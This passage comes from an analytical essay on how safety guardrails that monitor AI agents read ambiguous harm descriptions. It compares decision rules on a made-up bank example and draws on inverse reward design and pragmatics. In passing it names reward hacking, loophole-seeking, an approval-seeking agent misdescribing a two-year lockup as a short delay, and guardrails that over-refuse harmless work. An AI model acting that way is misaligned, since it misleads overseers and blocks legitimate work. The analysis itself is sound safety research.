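R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with roughly the same training loss. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Both should be small, according to the paper, because serious harm needs many errors that fit together and the training does not reward causing harm.

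In an appendix, they extend this argument to drift in the learned meanings of statements. They argue that isolated misunderstandings are as tolerable as other isolated mistakes, and that only drift coordinated towards H is dangerous. Such drift should be rare because it would tend to violate the constraints that paraphrases, entailments and contradictions impose. Where anchoring is weak, the Predictor should be uncertain, and this uncertainty should add to the estimated risk.

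But a misread word can coordinate errors by itself. Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot guardrail that must make 10,000 separate errors before the harm occurs, each in 1% of Predictors. If the errors were independent, the share of Predictors that make all of them would be 10^−20,000. They stress that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Errors caused by misreading "destroyed" would be far from independent. A Predictor that reads the word in the manager's sense will misjudge 10,000 deletions of duplicates in the same way, so if 1% of Predictors misread it like this, 1% will make all 10,000 errors.

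Bengio and colleagues recognise that a systematic collapse of meaning would be dangerous, but argue that it must be rare among Predictors with similar loss. Their argument is plausible for the contrived exception about the archive at night, which would clash with many texts, but the manager's sense is a coherent meaning that many people share, so it clashes with far fewer.

The theorem also can't be used to detect a misreading in the posterior itself. Whether a Predictor counts as dangerous depends on the probability of H under the exact posterior. If that posterior gives almost all its weight to the manager's reading, a Predictor that allows every duplicate to disappear counts as safe, even if the designers meant the lawyer's reading. The paper explicitly leaves open whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards.

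### Tests proposed and tests published

Bengio and colleagues want developers to test the semantic coverage assumption in any system they build. They suggest using minimal pairs, sentences that differ in only one respect, such as "The agent destroyed a record" and "The audit log states that the agent destroyed a record." The probabilities of these two sentences should differ when the log is known to be faulty. The Predictor's answer should stay the same when a question is paraphrased or translated, and its answers should be consistent with contradictions and entailments. Other tests would use factual syntax for subjects that the training data covered mostly through people's claims.

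These tests can detect a Predictor that confuses what is true with what is reported, or that gives inconsistent answers. They are worse at detecting a consistent misreading. A Predictor that always uses the manager's sense can pass every test if the test sentences fit that sense. Even choosing the paraphrases requires a decision about meaning, because "The agent erased a record beyond recovery" is a paraphrase for the manager but not for the lawyer.

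To test coverage directly, testers would need instructions whose writers can still say what they meant. The testers would describe an outcome completely, ask the Predictor whether it violates the instruction, and compare the answer with the writer's. Coverage would fail wherever the Predictor assigned high probability to an answer the writer rejected. Instructions with unusual in-house definitions would be the most informative, because their intended meaning differs from the common one.

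LawZero does not appear to have published any test of semantic coverage since the paper came out in July 2026. Its introduction to the design says that some assumptions "would benefit from empirical stress-testing". In late November, LawZero's research page listed three papers. The only one with experiments examines whether language models can detect disturbances in their internal activations, not semantic coverage. The page also omitted the July paper, so it is not a reliable record of LawZero's work.

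LawZero (2026) announced on 27 July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components of the Scientist AI at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional book excerpt from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027 and to use them first as a guardrail.

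## One ambiguous harm description under different decision rules

The averaging rule, the worst-case rule and the log-odds trigger can disagree about an action even when they use the same readings with the same weights. An invented example shows how far apart they can be. A bank has an AI agent that manages customers' money, and the designers have told it not to cause "serious financial harm". The agent proposes to move a customer's savings into a fixed-term account, which pays more interest but locks the money up for two years. The designers' phrase could mean at least three things, and all the figures here are invented too:

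| Reading of "serious financial harm" | Weight | Probability of harm if the agent moves the savings |
|---|---|---|
| Loss reading: she loses more than a tenth of her savings | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| Consent reading: she suffers any net loss she did not agree to | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Access reading: she loses access to money she may need | 0.05 | 0.6 |

The access reading is the least likely, but on that reading the transfer will probably do harm, because most customers need some of their savings within two years.

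### Opposite verdicts on one transfer

The averaging rule gives

0.70 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.0357

With a rejection threshold C of 0.05, the guardrail allows the transfer. The access reading contributes 0.03 to the weighted average, about 84% of it, so the verdict depends heavily on a weight that the designers probably can't estimate well. If that weight were 0.075 instead of 0.05, with the other two in the same proportion to each other, the average would be just above 0.05 and the guardrail would block the transfer.

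Under the worst-case rule, the verdict depends on the plausibility cutoff α. The access reading has 0.05 of the combined weight of itself and the readings above it, and the consent reading has 0.25 / 0.95, or about 0.26. At α = 0.1, the shortlist contains only the loss and consent readings, so the highest probability of harm is 0.02 and the guardrail allows the transfer. At α = 0.05 or below, the access reading joins the shortlist, the highest probability rises to 0.6, and the guardrail blocks the transfer.

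The rule of Proposition 3.3 compares the products of weight and harm, which are 0.0007, 0.005 and 0.03. The access reading has the largest product, so the guardrail estimates the harm at 0.6 and blocks. The 2025 check for at least one violated reading also blocks if the access reading counts as plausible, because the chance of violating at least one of the three readings is at least 0.6.

The log-odds trigger uses the same average as the averaging rule but compares it with the probability of harm if the agent leaves the savings where they are. Let that baseline be 0.001 on every reading. The rise is

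logit(0.0357) − logit(0.001) ≈ −3.30 − (−6.91) ≈ 3.6

which means that the transfer multiplies the odds of harm by about 37. A guardrail with θ = 2.3, which corresponds to a tenfold rise in the odds, withholds the transfer. So 0.0357 is low enough for one rule and too high for another. With a baseline of 0.005, the rise would be only 2.0 and the log-odds guardrail would allow the transfer as well.

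There is a case for blocking here, even though 0.0357 looks small, because the same intended reading applies to every case, as with the hundred deletions on the file server. If the agent makes the same transfer for a thousand customers, about one is harmed under the loss reading, 20 under the consent reading and 600 under the access reading. A bank that would accept 36 harmed customers, the number the average predicts, might not accept a 5% chance of 600.

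### What one labelled case can do

Bengio and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that their approach needs a process to produce information about harm, but they leave building it to future work. Labelled cases are one source of this information. Suppose the designers review an old incident in which a technical fault froze a customer's account for a weekend. She needed the money during that time but lost none of it. The designers label the incident "not serious financial harm". This label fits the loss and consent readings but not the access reading.

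Suppose also that the designers mislabel 5% of cases, whichever reading is the intended one. The label then has a probability of 0.95 under the first two readings and 0.05 under the access reading, whose weight becomes

(0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0028

The loss reading rises to about 0.735 and the consent reading to 0.262. The probabilities of harm on each reading stay the same, since the label is evidence about what the words mean and says nothing new about fixed-term accounts. But the estimates and verdicts change:

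| Rule | Before the label | After the label |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, C = 0.05 | 0.0357, allows | 0.0076, allows |
| Worst case, α = 0.1, C = 0.05 | 0.02, allows | 0.02, allows |
| Worst case, α = 0.05, C = 0.05 | 0.6, blocks | 0.02, allows |
| Proposition 3.3, C = 0.05 | 0.6, blocks | 0.02, allows |
| Log-odds trigger, θ = 2.3 | 3.6, withholds | 2.04, allows |

Every blocking verdict in the table flips. Under Proposition 3.3, the product for the access reading falls to 0.0017, below the consent reading's 0.0052, so the estimate now comes from the consent reading.

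A guardrail with α below 0.0028 would keep blocking the transfer. The access reading starts with the same weight as the lawyer's reading, so with δ at 0.1 the harm bound again requires an α below 0.005. An α of 0.004 meets that condition and still allows the transfer after one label. An α of 0.002 would require a second label, and two independent labels of this kind would cut the weight of the access reading to about 0.00015.

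The labelling errors would have to be independent, though. A designer who clicks the wrong button in one case out of twenty will probably label the next case correctly after a mistake. But a branch manager who believes that only lost money counts as harm will label every frozen account as harmless, so a hundred of her labels provide little more information than one. The 5% is then the chance that she has misunderstood the bank's policy, and collecting more labels from her doesn't reduce it.

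A wrong label can remove the intended reading, as the records clerk's slip could. If the designers meant the access reading, this happens 5% of the time. The other 95% of the time, they label the frozen account as harmful, which raises the weight of the access reading from 0.05 to exactly 0.5. The average harm of the transfer is then about 0.30, and every rule in the table blocks it.

In their list of open problems, Bengio and colleagues call it impractical to label numerous examples by hand. The bank needed only one labelled example, but it had to be one on which the three readings disagree. A labelled fraud would have been useless because all three readings count it as harm. To pick a frozen account for labelling, the designers or the system must already have thought of the access reading.

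### How refusals grow with the number of readings

Now suppose the shortlist contains the intended reading and twenty mistaken ones. Each mistaken reading wrongly flags 2% of harmless actions, meaning that it puts their probability of harm above C, and the flags are independent of each other. A harmless action gets past the worst-case rule only if none of the twenty flags it. The share that the guardrail blocks is

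1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33

Each mistaken reading blocks little of the agent's legitimate work on its own, but together they block a third of it. The share is about 6% with three mistaken readings and about 87% with a hundred.

How much the guardrail blocks depends heavily on whether the readings are independent. It blocks only 2% of actions if all twenty readings flag the same ones, and 40% if no two readings ever flag the same action. Readings of a single phrase probably overlap to some extent. For example, a reading that counts any delay in reaching one's money as harm will flag everything that the access reading flags, so including both blocks no more actions than including the broader one alone. The guardrail blocks the most when the readings are strict about different things, such as access, privacy, fees and the tax consequences of a transfer.

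Averaging is much less sensitive to the number of readings. If all twenty-one have the same weight, about 0.048, a single flag can't raise the average above 0.05 as long as the other readings give harm probabilities close to zero. A refusal then requires at least two readings to flag the same action, which happens for about 6% of harmless actions. However, averaging also fails to refuse an action that is hazardous only under the intended reading.

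In theories of risk measurement, this growth is a consequence of caution. *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (2021) considers preferences over pairs, each made up of a risk and a set of probability distributions called scenarios. One of its axioms, uncertainty aversion, holds that enlarging the set never makes the same risk more attractive, which the paper regards as reasonable for a decision maker who dislikes uncertainty. In a worst-case guardrail, this means that adding a reading to a fixed shortlist, however sensible the reading is, can create refusals but never remove one.

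### A hazard hidden by the average

The log-odds trigger has the opposite weakness, because a strict reading can make it too permissive. Suppose inflation is higher than any interest rate the bank offers. On the consent reading, with loss measured in purchasing power, let the customer's probability of a net loss be 0.99 whatever the agent does. Give this reading a weight of 0.25 and the loss reading a weight of 0.75. The agent proposes to put the savings into a speculative fund, which raises the probability of harm on the loss reading from 0.001 to 0.1.

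The averaged probabilities are

- if the agent does nothing, 0.25 × 0.99 + 0.75 × 0.001 = 0.248;
- if it buys the fund, 0.25 × 0.99 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3225.

The log-odds rise by about 0.37, which is below the trigger of 2.3, so the guardrail allows the purchase. Under the loss reading alone, which is the most probable, they would rise by 4.7, or about a hundredfold in the odds, and the purchase would clearly be blocked. A weight of just 0.012 on the consent reading is enough to bring the averaged rise below 2.3 and mask the hazard.

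Bengio and colleagues claimed in 2026 that a covered hazardous reading pushes the guardrail towards withholding. That is literally true here, since 0.37 is above zero, but the push is too weak to matter. In the earlier case of the overridden file-server guardrail, past harm hid further harm of the same kind, whereas here nothing has gone wrong yet, and the danger on one reading is hidden by another reading on which the agent's choice makes no difference.

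An absolute threshold would block the fund, but it would also block every other action. With the consent reading at 0.99, the average can't fall below about 0.25, so a guardrail with C at 0.05 would block even a payment of the customer's electricity bill. The worst-case rule would do the same. The 2026 guardrail sensibly avoids this by measuring the change that an action makes, but its flaw is that it averages over readings before making the comparison.

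A guardrail could instead compare each reading with its own baseline. For a reading *r*, the rise is

Δ_r = logit P(H = 1 | release, r) − logit P(H = 1 | withhold, r)

For the speculative fund, Δ_r is 0 on the consent reading and 4.7 on the loss reading. For the electricity bill, it is 0 on both. The guardrail could use either the highest Δ_r on the shortlist or the weighted average of Δ_r. Either rule blocks the fund and allows the bill.

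Taking the maximum rise and taking the weighted average give different results for the fixed-term account, where the rises are 0 on the loss reading, 3.0 on the consent reading and 7.3 on the access reading. The maximum blocks the transfer even after the label has removed the access reading from the shortlist, because 3.0 is above the threshold of 2.3. Yet the probability of harm on the consent reading is only 0.02. The weighted average is 1.1, which allows the transfer even before the label arrives. Taking the maximum therefore makes the guardrail stricter than the original trigger, while averaging makes it more lenient towards a rare reading on which harm is likely.

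Designers could also let a reading block an action only if it gives both a rise of at least θ and a probability of harm above C. The access reading would then block the fixed-term account for as long as it stayed on the shortlist, while the consent reading would not. The loss reading would block the fund. Alternatively, designers could measure the increase in plain probability instead of log-odds. Averaging would then cause no problem, because a reading on which nothing changes contributes zero. The fund raises the averaged probability by 0.074 and the fixed-term account by 0.035, so a limit of 0.05 separates them. But plain differences are tiny for rare catastrophes. An action that raised the chance of a bank collapse from one in a million to one in a thousand would fall far below the limit, even though its log-odds would rise by 6.9.

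### Maximin expected utility

Economists and philosophers have studied similar choices for decades using imprecise probabilities, which replace a single probability distribution with a set of them. Weirich introduces the subject in *Risk’s Place in Decision Rules* with a simplified version of Ellsberg's paradox. One urn contains fifty red and fifty green balls, and another contains a hundred red and green balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the first urn whether red or green wins, though no single probability assignment can explain both preferences.

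The averaging rule treats the fixed-term account the same as an action with a 0.0357 probability of harm on all three readings. The worst-case rule with α at 0.05 blocks the fixed-term account and allows the other action, as someone who avoids the unknown urn would.

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this attitude a formal basis, now known as maximin expected utility. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) explains that the decision maker regards a set of distributions as plausible, calculates each option's lowest expected utility across the set, and picks the option with the highest such value. This is close to the worst-case rule if readings replace distributions and harm replaces lost utility, except that a guardrail compares one action with a threshold instead of ranking several.

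Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin had proposed an even closer version, which includes a counterpart to the cutoff α. According to Weirich, they rank distributions by reliability, discard those below a threshold, and take the worst case over the rest. He separates two kinds of risk in their proposal. Epistemic risk is the danger of discarding the correct distribution, and the decision maker chooses how much of it to accept by setting the threshold. Pragmatic risk is the danger of a bad outcome, and the rule itself imposes caution about it. Similarly, the bank's designers can accept more epistemic risk by raising α from 0.05 to 0.1, but once the access reading is on the list, they can't make the guardrail slightly less cautious about it.

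Weirich also points out that maximin's recommendation can change when someone divides the possible states more finely. A shortlist of readings has a related problem. Suppose a designer splits the access reading into ten variants, according to how long the customer goes without her money and how badly she needs it. Each has a weight of 0.005 and, for simplicity, the same harm probability of 0.6. The weights still add up to 0.05, so the designer's beliefs haven't changed. But at α = 0.05 all ten variants fall off the shortlist, and the guardrail allows the transfer. The decision under Proposition 3.3's rule also flips, since each variant has a product of 0.003, less than the consent reading's 0.005. The average stays at 0.0357 and the log-odds still rise by 3.6. Anyone who uses a cutoff therefore needs a policy on what counts as one reading, and the 2024 harm bound doesn't supply one.

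Weirich prefers a more permissive rule, which he takes from the statistician I. J. Good. It accepts any option that maximises expected utility under at least one distribution in the set. A guardrail using this rule would allow an action if at least one plausible reading put the harm below the threshold, so the loss reading alone would be enough to allow the fixed-term account. That may suit a person choosing for herself, especially since Weirich counts the risk itself as part of each outcome. It would be a poor defence against an agent that searches for loopholes, because the agent could choose whichever reading suited its plan. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) uses a simple numerical example to compare six such rules.

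A worst-case decision rule can refuse actions one at a time that it would accept together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. A worst-case decision maker who considers the bets separately refuses both, because each could have an expected loss of 10. Accepting both guarantees a profit of 5. In the same way, a guardrail that checks one step at a time may refuse to lock up the customer's savings even when the agent's next step would be to arrange free credit for the same two years. Checking the whole plan would avoid that refusal.

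The encyclopedia also discusses belief inertia, which affects designers who don't want to commit to exact weights. Suppose they give the access reading a weight between 0.01 and 0.2. The label on the frozen account narrows this range to between about 0.0005 and 0.013. But if they claim no knowledge of the weight and allow every value from 0 to 1, the range stays at 0 to 1 no matter how many fallible labels they observe. The entry mentions one possible remedy, discarding starting weights that make the observed evidence extremely improbable, but notes that the details still need work.

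### When a reading with little weight dominates

Research on moral uncertainty concerns how to act when several ethical theories might be right. The best-known proposal is to multiply each theory's evaluation of an action by the credence (degree of belief) in that theory and add up the results. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) uses the example of a firefighting robot to show how a theory with very low credence can determine the result. The robot has time for only one of two rooms. A collapsed person lies in the right-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are in the left-hand one. Under a utilitarian theory with a credence of 0.99, the left room scores −1 and the right −2. Under a duty-based theory with a credence of 0.01, they score −10,000 and −1,000. The weighted sums are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the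 robot goes right, even though the theory with 99% of the credence favors the left.

Szabo and colleagues call this fanaticism. They prove that it can occur under both the weighted sum and maximin, however low the credence of the dominating theory. In the bank example, maximin without a plausibility cutoff would let the access reading decide the verdict even at a weight of one in a billion. The cutoff exists to prevent this.

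The parallel is weaker than it looks for the averaging rule, because the duty-based theory dominates through its very large numbers, whereas a probability of harm can't exceed 1. A reading with a weight of 0.05 can add at most 0.05 to the average, so with C at 0.05 it can never block an action alone. This protection disappears if the designers weigh harms by severity. Suppose they add a reading with a weight of 0.001 on which every transfer has an even chance of costing someone a million pounds. That reading alone adds £500 to the expected cost of each transfer.

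The log-odds trigger is also more sensitive than plain averaging to readings with little weight. With a baseline of 0.001, a reading on which harm is certain needs a weight of only about 0.009 to raise the odds tenfold. If the baseline is one in a million, a weight of one in 100,000 is enough. Only the paper's clipping of very small probabilities limits this effect.

To avoid fanaticism, Szabo and colleagues propose a weighted median and a trimmed mean, which ignores the most extreme evaluations at either end up to a chosen share of the credence. With a share of 0.1, trimming removes the access reading from the bank example and leaves an average of 0.006 over the other two. The median is 0.001, the value on the loss reading. Both rules allow the transfer to the fixed-term account. Szabo and colleagues also show that, under the median, a theory with more than half of the credence decides the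 result, whatever is at stake on the others. Under the median, the bank's guardrail would allow the transfer even if harm were certain on both the consent and the access readings, which together have a weight of 0.3. That is hard to defend in a safety check, so the trimmed mean with a small share seems better. But it too would remove the access reading before anyone had found out whether the designers meant it.

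Credences in ethical theories also come from different sources than credences in the meaning of an instruction. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which trains agents to compromise between theories, suggests taking credences in the theories from the designer's beliefs or from a survey of the people affected. For an instruction, a survey would measure which meaning is popular, and the designers may have meant something else. The designers can usually resolve the ambiguity by saying what they meant, but no one can settle the dispute between utilitarianism and its rivals that way.

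### What a question is worth

The guardrail could ask the designers what they meant instead of allowing or blocking the transfer. To put a value on their answer, suppose the transfer earns the customer an extra £100 in interest and the designers count each case of the harm they wanted to prevent as a £2,000 cost. These amounts fit a threshold of 0.05, since a 5% chance of losing £2,000 cancels a £100 gain. Ignoring the small baseline risk, the transfer is worth £98 on the loss reading, £60 on the consent reading and −£1,100 on the access reading.

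Without asking, a guardrail that follows the averaging rule allows the transfer, for an expected value of

0.70 × £98 + 0.25 × £60 − 0.05 × £1,100 = £28.60

If this guardrail asks first and gets a correct answer, it blocks the transfer only when the designers meant the access reading. Its expected value rises to £83.60, so the answer is worth £55 to it. The answer is worth the most, the full £83.60, to an over-cautious guardrail that would otherwise have blocked the transfer and gained nothing.

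The guardrail only needs to ask the designers whether it counts as serious financial harm if a customer can't reach money she needs. It doesn't need to know which of the three readings is right, because the choice between the loss and consent readings makes no difference to this transfer. A question about that choice would be worth nothing here, though it might matter for another action. If the designers answer wrongly 5% of the time, their reply to the first question provides the same evidence as the label on the frozen account. Asking the first question is then worth about £48 to the averaging guardrail and £77 to the blocking one.

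The same answer applies to every customer, so for a thousand similar transfers, one correct reply is worth £55,000 to the averaging guardrail and removes the 5% chance of harming 600 people. Asking also helps the guardrail with twenty mistaken readings. If it refers each flagged action to the designers and they answer reliably, every "harmless" reply eliminates at least one mistaken reading. It will ask about at most twenty harmless actions, and on average the last mistaken reading will be gone after about 180 harmless actions. Without answers, it would keep blocking a third of harmless actions indefinitely.

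Good proved that, roughly speaking, free information has positive expected value for a decision maker with exact probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that sets of probabilities undermine this result to some extent, because new evidence can widen the range of a probability. A direct answer about what a phrase means is unlikely to widen the range, but a vague one might. For example, the answer "use common sense" could leave the designers' meaning as uncertain as before and add a second phrase to interpret.

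Sometimes the designers will realize that they never thought about locked accounts. Their answer is then a decision, so the guardrail should not treat it as fallible evidence about an earlier intention. The designers should rewrite the instruction so that the guardrail no longer has to infer what it means for locked accounts. The guardrail should also write the question to the designers, because an agent that gains from approval could describe two years without access to one's savings as a short delay.

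## Inverse reward design: inferring what the author of an instruction meant

The weights in the bank example (0.70, 0.25 and 0.05) were made up, but a real guardrail needs a way to obtain them. The 2026 LawZero predictor would get them by finding the meanings that best compress human text. An older method models how the person who wrote the instruction chooses what to write, then uses that model to infer what she wanted from what she wrote. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) works this method out in full for robots. The instruction there is a reward function, a formula that scores everything the robot might do, rather than a sentence.

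### A written reward as evidence

Alice, an engineer, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She expects it to encounter only grass and dirt paths, so she never thinks about lava, and her reward formula has no penalty for it. If the robot later encounters lava and follows the formula literally, it drives in.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call Alice's formula the proxy reward, and what she really wants the true reward. The robot knows the proxy and the training environment, which is the world Alice had in mind when she wrote the proxy. To infer the true reward, the robot assumes that the more true reward a robot would get in the training environment by following a proxy, the more likely Alice is to write that proxy.

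Each path through the world has a list of features, such as the number of steps on grass. A reward function *w* gives every feature a score, and the reward of a path is the sum of each feature times its score. Write w̃ for the proxy, w\* for the true reward and M̃ for the training environment. Let φ̃ be the average features of the paths that a robot takes when it follows w̃ in M̃. The likelihood is then

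P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × w\* · φ̃)

The number β (unrelated to the β in Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent) measures how good Alice is at her job. At β = 0 she writes formulas at random, and as β grows she more reliably writes the one that works best. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(w\* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · φ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every proxy that Alice could have written, so that their probabilities sum to one.

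Suppose Alice could write only two formulas. One penalises grass and sends the robot round by the path, and the other ignores grass and sends it across the lawn. The detour is worth 2 points more to her than the shortcut if she cares about the lawn, and 1 point less if she doesn't, because it is slower. With β at 1, she writes the penalty with probability 0.88 if she cares and 0.27 if she doesn't. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that she cares, seeing the penalty raises it to 0.77. With β at 3 it rises to 0.95, and with β at 0 it stays at 0.5.

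The training environment has no lava, so the lava feature in φ̃ is zero whichever proxy Alice writes. Suppose two true rewards differ only in that one heavily penalizes lava and the other gives it zero weight. They have the same exponential and the same Z, so the odds between them remain the prior odds for every value of β. The robot learns from the formula that Alice cares about grass but learns nothing about lava, whereas if it took her proxy literally, it would conclude that lava was harmless.

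Z is hard to compute because it requires solving a separate planning problem for each possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations, one of which uses a random sample of proxies. The other sums over paths instead, which amounts to assuming that Alice gave β demonstrations of the behaviour her proxy produces in training.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran their tests in Lavaland, a grid of squares. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had 5% lava. They compared a robot that followed the proxy literally with robots that inferred the true reward and planned cautiously, counting the runs in which each robot touched lava.

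In the simplest version, the robot could recognise each type of terrain, including lava. Another version imitated reward hacking, where an agent scores well by exploiting a flaw in the reward formula. The robot had two sensors that always agreed during training, but in the test, one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. The inferring robot treated a reward based on either sensor as equally plausible and went to a target that both recognised. In these two versions, inferring robots reliably avoided the lava that literal ones drove into.

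The harder versions had no lava detector. Each terrain produced a noisy pattern of 50 numbers, and the simulated designer gave +1 to the target, +0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass but forgot about lava. When the researchers fitted the proxy directly to the raw numbers, the results were close to those in the simple versions. When a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, all the robots did much worse. The classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target, and the robots that inferred the designer's wishes had to do so using those labels.

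No person wrote a reward function for these tests. The proxies were random in the simple versions and preset in the others. The results therefore show that the inference can work when the robot knows the training environment, but they don't show that real designers write reward functions the way the formula assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list studies with people and models of systematic mistakes as future work.

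### Planning for the worst reward

A robot that maximised its expected reward would still drive into lava after learning that the score for lava was equally likely to be +10 or −10, because the average is zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of reward functions from the posterior and have the robot pick the path whose lowest reward across the sample is highest. This is the worst-case rule, with a random sample in place of the plausibility cutoff.

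The robot can pick the worst function once for a whole path or again at every step. Picking at every step is more cautious, because different functions can count against different steps, and it also worked much better. The researchers suspect this is because each sampled function then needs to be pessimistic about only one kind of terrain, whereas picking once requires a single function that is pessimistic about all of them. A guardrail that samples readings would have the same difficulty with "Do not destroy company records", since one sampled reading might need to be strict about both "destroy" and "records" to reveal a danger.

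Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this caution makes the robot avoid good things it has never seen as well as bad ones, even "a giant pot of gold". They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to fixing this.

"Inverse Reward Design" also found that a worst-case planner needs a common reference point. Suppose the left path earns 5 points under one reward function and 3 under another, while the right path earns 1 and 4. The planner goes left, because the worst case there is 3 rather than 1. If both paths are scored relative to the right one, the right path earns 0 under both functions and the left earns 4 and −1, so the planner goes right, even though the preferences haven't changed. Of the reference points tested, the average features from training worked best, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps.

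A guardrail that compares probabilities of harm avoids this problem because those probabilities share one scale. The problem returns, as fanaticism does, once designers weigh harms by severity, because no formula can determine how many pounds someone would have to lose for the loss to be as bad as a month without access to their savings.

### From word choice to weights

The same inference works for a phrase. *r* is again a reading and *u* is the wording its author chose:

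P(r | u) ∝ P(r) × P(u | r)

Suppose the three readings of the bank's instruction have equal prior weights. Designers who mean large losses write "serious financial harm" 28% of the time, and those who mean any loss without consent write it 10% of the time. Those who mean loss of access write it 2% of the time, because they usually write something like "do not lock up customers' money". Dividing each figure by their sum, 0.40, gives posterior weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Only the proportions matter, so it makes no difference that all three groups usually write something else. The posterior weights also depend on the prior. If complaints about frozen accounts had raised the prior of the access reading to 0.6 and left 0.2 for each of the others, its posterior weight would be 0.14.

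These figures assume that designers chose their words carefully and had thought about locked accounts. If half of all designers are careless and write "serious financial harm" 20% of the time whatever they mean, the chances of writing the phrase become 24%, 15% and 11%. Suppose instead that designers were careful but never thought about locked accounts. In the cases they did consider, such as frauds and bad investments, customers who lost their money also lost access to it. Designers who would have wanted to protect access then had no reason to word the instruction differently from those who meant large losses, so they too have a 28% chance of writing the phrase.

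| Assumption about the designers | Loss reading | Consent reading | Access reading | Average probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, and thought about locked accounts | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| Half of them careless | 0.480 | 0.300 | 0.220 | 0.138 |
| Careful, but overlooked locked accounts | 0.424 | 0.152 | 0.424 | 0.258 |

With a rejection threshold of 0.05, the averaging rule allows the transfer to the fixed-term account in the first row and blocks it in the other two. The phrase and the probability of harm under each reading are the same in all three rows.

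Carelessness pulls all the weights towards the prior, whereas an oversight raises the weight only of readings that differ from the obvious one in the situation the designers missed, just as the robot became unsure about lava but not about grass. The method is attractive for a guardrail because it adds caution only where the author had no reason to be precise. But the robot in Lavaland knew which world Alice had in mind. Few people who write a harm description record the cases they were thinking of, so a guardrail would have to infer them from minutes, test cases or the products that existed at the time.

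*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats a user's prompt as the proxy and her unstated intention as the true reward. The intention includes options she rejected without writing down why, and an agent can follow the prompt exactly while violating the intention. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) again treats the true reward as a random variable that the proxy only approximates. Given the true reward, the proxy provides no further information about the environment the agent will face.

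### What a cooperative speaker would have said

The invented 2% rests on a thought that people have all the time: if she had meant that, she would have said so. Linguists call this kind of reasoning pragmatics, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their own method as its counterpart for rewards, with the designer in the role of the speaker. The rational speech act model makes the reasoning exact in three steps. A literal listener L₀ knows only which meanings fit an utterance. A speaker S chooses words that would lead this listener to the right meaning *m* without costing too much effort. A pragmatic listener L₁ works backwards from the speaker's choice:

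S(u | m) ∝ exp{β × [log L₀(m | u) − cost(u)]}

L₁(m | u) ∝ S(u | m) × P(m)

*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) illustrates the steps with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker has to pick out one of them with a single word, "blue", "green", "square" or "circle", and says "blue". The literal listener considers the blue square and the blue circle equally likely. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else. With β at 1 and no utterance costs, she says "blue" half the time if she means the blue square and a third of the time if she means the blue circle. The pragmatic listener therefore assigns a probability of 0.6 to the blue square and 0.4 to the blue circle.

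The effort of more precise wording can cancel this inference. If "circle" takes enough extra effort to make the speaker half as inclined to use it, the two objects are equally likely again. Similarly, in the bank example, if the designers could protect access exactly only by writing a paragraph of legal definitions, their failure to write one is weak evidence of what they meant.

Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, tested whether people draw such inferences when the speaker is a machine. In their study, 114 participants monitored four simulated drones while a voice assistant announced problems. One version of the assistant described every problem in full. The other shortened an alert to "battery low" when it predicted that the participant would know which drone was meant. Participants understood the shortened alerts almost as reliably as the full ones, and caught more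 problems overall with the second version. With a guardrail, a person writes and the machine interprets, but one worry that Das and colleagues raise still applies. A listener can take an omission to mean that the speaker thought the detail unnecessary, or that she overlooked it. The bank's guardrail must choose between these two readings for locked accounts, and the table shows how much depends on that choice.

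*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to an assistant that follows instructions in a puzzle where a person needs keys to reach one of four gems. She might ask for "the red key" when there are three red keys. The assistant assumes that she has a plan for both of them and that her request summarises part of it. For each possible plan, a language model scores how likely her words would be, and the assistant multiplies that score by how well the plan explains her moves so far. On average, it gave the true goal a probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 using only her words and 0.31 using only her moves. Human judges averaged 0.67.

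The difference between 0.55 and 0.74 suggests that a guardrail should use evidence of what authors do as well as what they write. If the bank's designers have approved fixed-term accounts for customers before, that is evidence against the access reading. But the puzzle has only four possible goals, and Tan and colleagues' implementation lists every possibility, which would not work for the meanings of "harm". The assistant also acts on the average over goals, which is reasonable for fetching keys, where a mistake adds a few steps.

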